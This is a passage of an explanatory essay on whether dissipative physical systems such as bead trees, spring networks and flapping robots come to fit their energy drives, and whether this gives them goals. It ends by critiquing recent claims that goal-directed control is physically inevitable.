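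If this mechanism is right, electric forces pull the tree's tip towards charge without the tree comparing one place with another, and the tree draws more current where there is more charge. But the model has only one dimension and does not yet explain how a tree can cross a region with little charge to reach one with more.

According to a 2020 review by Kondepudi and colleagues, when several trees share a dish and a disturbance lowers the total current, the trees coordinate their movements until the current recovers. This could be because they share a supply of charge, so each tree changes the charge that the others respond to. The separate loops that regulate body temperature coordinate in a similar way.

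The review also describes pellets of the chemical benzoquinone that float on water. As a pellet dissolves, it changes the surface tension around it, which pushes it along. Several pellets tend to gather into a moving flock, which usually heads for water that contains less benzoquinone. The pellets dissolve faster there, so their entropy production rises. But when one pellet in the flock contains iron, a weak magnet above the dish can make the whole flock gather underneath it and stay there. Staying in one place is unlikely to help the flock find water with less benzoquinone, so entropy production alone does not predict where a flock will go.

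### More current, but perhaps not the most

De Bari and colleagues see the trees as evidence for the maximum entropy production hypothesis, which holds that systems far from equilibrium tend towards the states that produce entropy fastest. (Close to equilibrium, as Prigogine proved, entropy production falls to a minimum instead.)

The group acknowledges that the hypothesis is not a general law, and gives an ordinary resistor as a counterexample. Suppose a 10-ohm resistor starts at 300 kelvin with a constant 10 volts across it. It draws 1 amp and dissipates 10 watts, so its entropy production is 10/300 ≈ 0.033 watts per kelvin. Its resistance rises as it heats up. If it reaches 12 ohms at 350 kelvin, the power falls to 8.3 watts and the entropy production falls by nearly 30 per cent, to 0.024 watts per kelvin.

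Even for the beads, the evidence shows that the current increases, not that it reaches a maximum. In the journal's *Review Reports* on the 2020 article, an anonymous referee asked about trees with trunks two beads wide or branches that join up. Such trees might conduct better than any that form by themselves, so if someone built one by hand and it fell apart when the voltage came on, that would count against the hypothesis. De Bari and colleagues concede that the beads have too many possible arrangements for anyone to tell whether the current has reached its maximum. The tilting experiments also suggest that beads can get stuck, since short trees may need a shake before they join into longer ones that draw more current.

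Around 1990, other physicists described a similar dish of beads as settling into a state of minimum dissipation. Kondepudi and colleagues criticised that theory as too general to predict how the beads would move. The maximum entropy production hypothesis has the same weakness, but the charge model correctly predicted the faster swing after release.

### Over a barrier and unlikely to return

Since 2013, the physicist Jeremy England has looked for a more general reason why driven matter might come to fit whatever drives it. He starts from the idea that a change that releases heat is hard to reverse. In 1999, Gavin Crooks showed that if a sequence of events releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same sequence in reverse, with any outside drive also reversed. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion.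 If Q is 6kT, the sequence is about 400 times as likely as its reverse.

Suppose a clump of molecules has to cross an energy barrier of 10kT to change shape. Thermal jostling alone carries it over about once in 22,000 attempts. If its present shape lets it absorb 6kT from a source such as light or shaking, jostling has to supply only 4kT, and the clump crosses about once in 55 attempts. It then loses the absorbed energy as heat. If its new shape does not absorb energy in the same way, it will cross back only about once in 22,000 attempts.

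England calls the result dissipative adaptation. After many such changes, the clump tends to have a shape it could reach only by absorbing energy from that source, so it may look well adapted to the source. But the clump won't necessarily keep absorbing energy. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note can absorb energy until it shatters, and the pieces no longer resonate with the note.

In 2017, Jordan Horowitz and England tested the idea by simulating a network of random chemical reactions in which only rare combinations of concentrations gave access to a strong outside source of energy. Over long times, the network tended towards finely tuned states in which the outside forcing was extreme.

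### Springs that hold and springs that snap

In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated 20 particles on a line. Springs between pairs of particles formed and broke at random, while a regular force pushed one particle back and forth. The particles can be connected in roughly 10³⁹ ways, and the connections determine the network's natural frequencies of vibration. A network absorbs the most energy when one of these frequencies matches the frequency of the push and the pushed particle moves in that vibration.

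In the first version, stretching a spring made it less likely to break. A spring whose stretching stored 3kT of energy broke about a twentieth as often as a relaxed one. Under this rule, the networks became unusually rich in vibrations at the frequency of the push and absorbed more energy than random networks. The push reduced the number of springs, but this did not explain the result, because undriven networks with equally few springs had no such excess.

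This happens because a network in resonance stretches its springs further, and stretched springs last longer, so a network that happens to resonate tends to keep the connections that make it resonate. To test whether this was dissipative adaptation, Kachman and colleagues compared changes that increased a network's absorption with changes that reduced it. The increases were harder to reverse, and the network absorbed more extra energy during them, as England's idea predicts.

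Kachman and colleagues then changed the rule so that stretching made a spring more likely to break. Resonant networks now broke apart, leaving networks that did not resonate at the frequency of the push and absorbed less energy than undriven ones. The researchers call these networks "shattered" but still count them as dissipative adaptation, because their structure also reflects energy absorbed in the past.

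This is consistent, but it means that dissipative adaptation alone does not predict whether a system will come to absorb more or less energy, which depends on how its bonds respond to strain. Kachman and colleagues note that molecular bonds usually break faster under strain, so the rule that led to less absorption is the more familiar one in chemistry.

### Robots that settle where they scatter least

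England later worked on a rule that does not involve absorbed energy. Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, tested it with small robots that each have two motorised arms. The arms do not touch the floor, so a robot cannot travel on its own, but a few robots inside a ring push one another around. Each robot's arms repeat a programmed pattern, and no robot has instructions about how the group should move.

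The rule generalises a known effect in which particles in a fluid drift out of hot regions and collect in cold ones. They collect there because they move about less and so take longer to leave, not because the cold attracts them. Chvykov and colleagues propose that a group of robots likewise spends most of its time in arrangements where the flapping arms scatter it least.

They call the amount of irregular movement rattling. To estimate it for an arrangement q, they start the system there, watch it briefly, and record how the coordinates vary and how those variations go together. These numbers form a table called the covariance matrix, C(q), and the rattling is

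R(q) = ½ ln det C(q),

where det stands for the determinant, a single number calculated from the table. If the coordinates vary independently, it is the product of their variances. The long-run probability of finding the system in q is then approximately proportional to

e^(−γR(q)),

where γ is a constant close to 1 that depends on the system.

Suppose an arrangement has two independent coordinates, and each varies a tenth as much as it does in another arrangement. Each variance is then a hundredth as large, so the determinant is a ten-thousandth as large and R is lower by ½ ln 10,000 ≈ 4.6. If γ is 1, the calmer arrangement is 100 times as likely.

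With three robots, the group spent more than 99 per cent of its time in 0.1 per cent of the possible arrangements. A favoured arrangement was therefore, on average, about 100,000 times as likely as one of the others. In the favoured arrangements, the robots moved around one another in regular patterns that the researchers call dances. Even large movements add little to rattling if they are regular.

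Chvykov and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated particle moving at random in two dimensions, a random network of 1,000 states, 15 simulated robots, and three real robots. The first three systems followed the predicted relationship with γ close to 1. For the real robots, γ differed from 1, but rattling still predicted which arrangements would be common. The result is strong because brief observations of single arrangements predicted where the group would spend its time over the long run.

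The formula also predicted what would happen if the robots switched at random between two arm patterns, A and B:

1/p(A+B) is proportional to 1/p(A) + 1/p(B)

Here p is the probability of an arrangement under each pattern. If one arrangement scores 10 under both patterns and another scores 100 under A and 1 under B, switching between the patterns gives the first a score of 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 and the second a score of 1/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 1. The robots should therefore spend more time in arrangements that are calm under both patterns, and in the experiments they did. When the researchers made the arm movements less predictable, the dances gradually broke up.

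The rule is only approximate. It assumes that the system's movements are complicated enough to be effectively random, and Chvykov and colleagues can construct exceptions. It may also fail when arrangements differ about as much in energy as in rattling.

Ashby's homeostat works similarly, since it keeps whatever settings do not trigger further changes. But its relays are all-or-nothing, whereas rattling varies by degree.

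### Fitting a drive and having a goal

The trees, the springs and the robots all end up in states that depend closely on what drives them, but this is not enough to give them a goal. A riverbed also comes to fit the river that carves it, but few people would say that the riverbed is trying to carry water.

Changing the drive helps to show what a system maintains. When Chvykov and colleagues programmed a different arm pattern, the robots settled into mostly different dances. They did nothing to preserve the old ones, so keeping up a particular dance was not their goal. The tendency towards low rattling did persist, but this alone doesn't show a goal, because a marble's tendency to roll downhill persists too. The bead tree is a better candidate for having a goal, because it returns to a similar level of current after damage, even if its shape has changed.

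López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that the most basic goal a system can generate for itself is to become and remain a viable whole. De Bari and colleagues come close to claiming that the trees have this goal. They argue that drawing more current makes a tree more stable, so its movements help it to last. Long trees recover their length more often, which gives this argument some support. A better test would be to make more current available to a tree in a place where it would break up. If the tree moved there, it would be following the charge rather than preserving itself.

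Even if the tree passed this test, it would lack closure of constraints, because it doesn't make the beads, the ring or the voltage. The tree falls apart when someone turns off the power, but the beads remain intact and can form another tree when the power comes back.

Dissipation also doesn't distinguish living things from nonliving ones. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) lists typhoons, convection cells and ocean currents among dissipative structures. Measuring how much something dissipates doesn't help either, because a person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, while an electric heater in the same room can give off 2,000 watts and so produce entropy about 20 times as fast.

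Another anonymous referee disputed the 2020 review's sharp distinction between dissipative structures and machines, because continuing processes also maintain structures inside some industrial equipment. In a fluidised-bed reactor, for example, a flow of gas or liquid keeps solid particles churning in a pattern that lasts only as long as the flow. The referee recommended rejecting the article but did not dispute its experimental results. This is a good objection to using dissipation to separate organisms from machines, but it leaves open whether organisms differ in some other way, such as by making their own parts.

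*Dissipative Learning* (2026) widens the category further, claiming that artificial neural networks in training meet all four conditions for a dissipative structure: exchange with the surroundings, distance from equilibrium, feedback, and the export of entropy. It bases the claim about equilibrium on the difference between the trained connection strengths and the random ones at the start. But trained strengths can be stored on an unpowered disk for years without changing, whereas a convection cell disappears soon after the heat is turned off. The comparison may still be useful as an analogy, but this difference is a reason not to take it literally.

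### Is goal-directed control inevitable?

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim. It argues that in a system with a lasting source of energy and strict limits on how it can use that source, the formation of "goal-directed control is inevitable". Fagan reasons that strongly driven systems favour whatever structures use up an energy difference fastest, and that a system that predicts and controls its surroundings can reach energy that simple processes such as turbulence cannot. Fagan compares this to the start of convection in a heated liquid.

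The argument depends on the claim that systems tend towards states that dissipate energy faster, which Fagan presents as a conjecture. The experiments and simulations give it mixed support. Bead trees come to draw more current, and spring networks that hold together when stretched come to dissipate more energy. But a heated resistor comes to dissipate less, as do networks whose springs snap under strain. The robots settle where their arms scatter them least, whether or not that uses more energy.

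Fagan could reply that none of these systems needs prediction to reach its energy, so they do not test the conjecture where it matters. That is fair, but it also means that they provide no evidence that control would appear if it were needed. Fagan's theory does not require control on the Moon, because bare rock can absorb sunlight and radiate heat without it, and no control that we know of has developed there in more than four billion years, despite the steep energy difference between sunlight and cold space. But where energy is hard to reach, it may stay unused, as coal did underground for hundreds of millions of years before anyone burned it in an engine.

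Fagan's theory also takes the goal as given. It measures intelligence as useful work per unit of information irreversibly processed, and work counts as goal-directed only after someone has specified which effects on the surroundings are relevant to the goal. For the bead tree, one observer could choose current and another closeness to the electrode, and the same movement might score well on both. Even if physics did guarantee efficient control, the theory would still not explain what makes either of these the tree's own goal.
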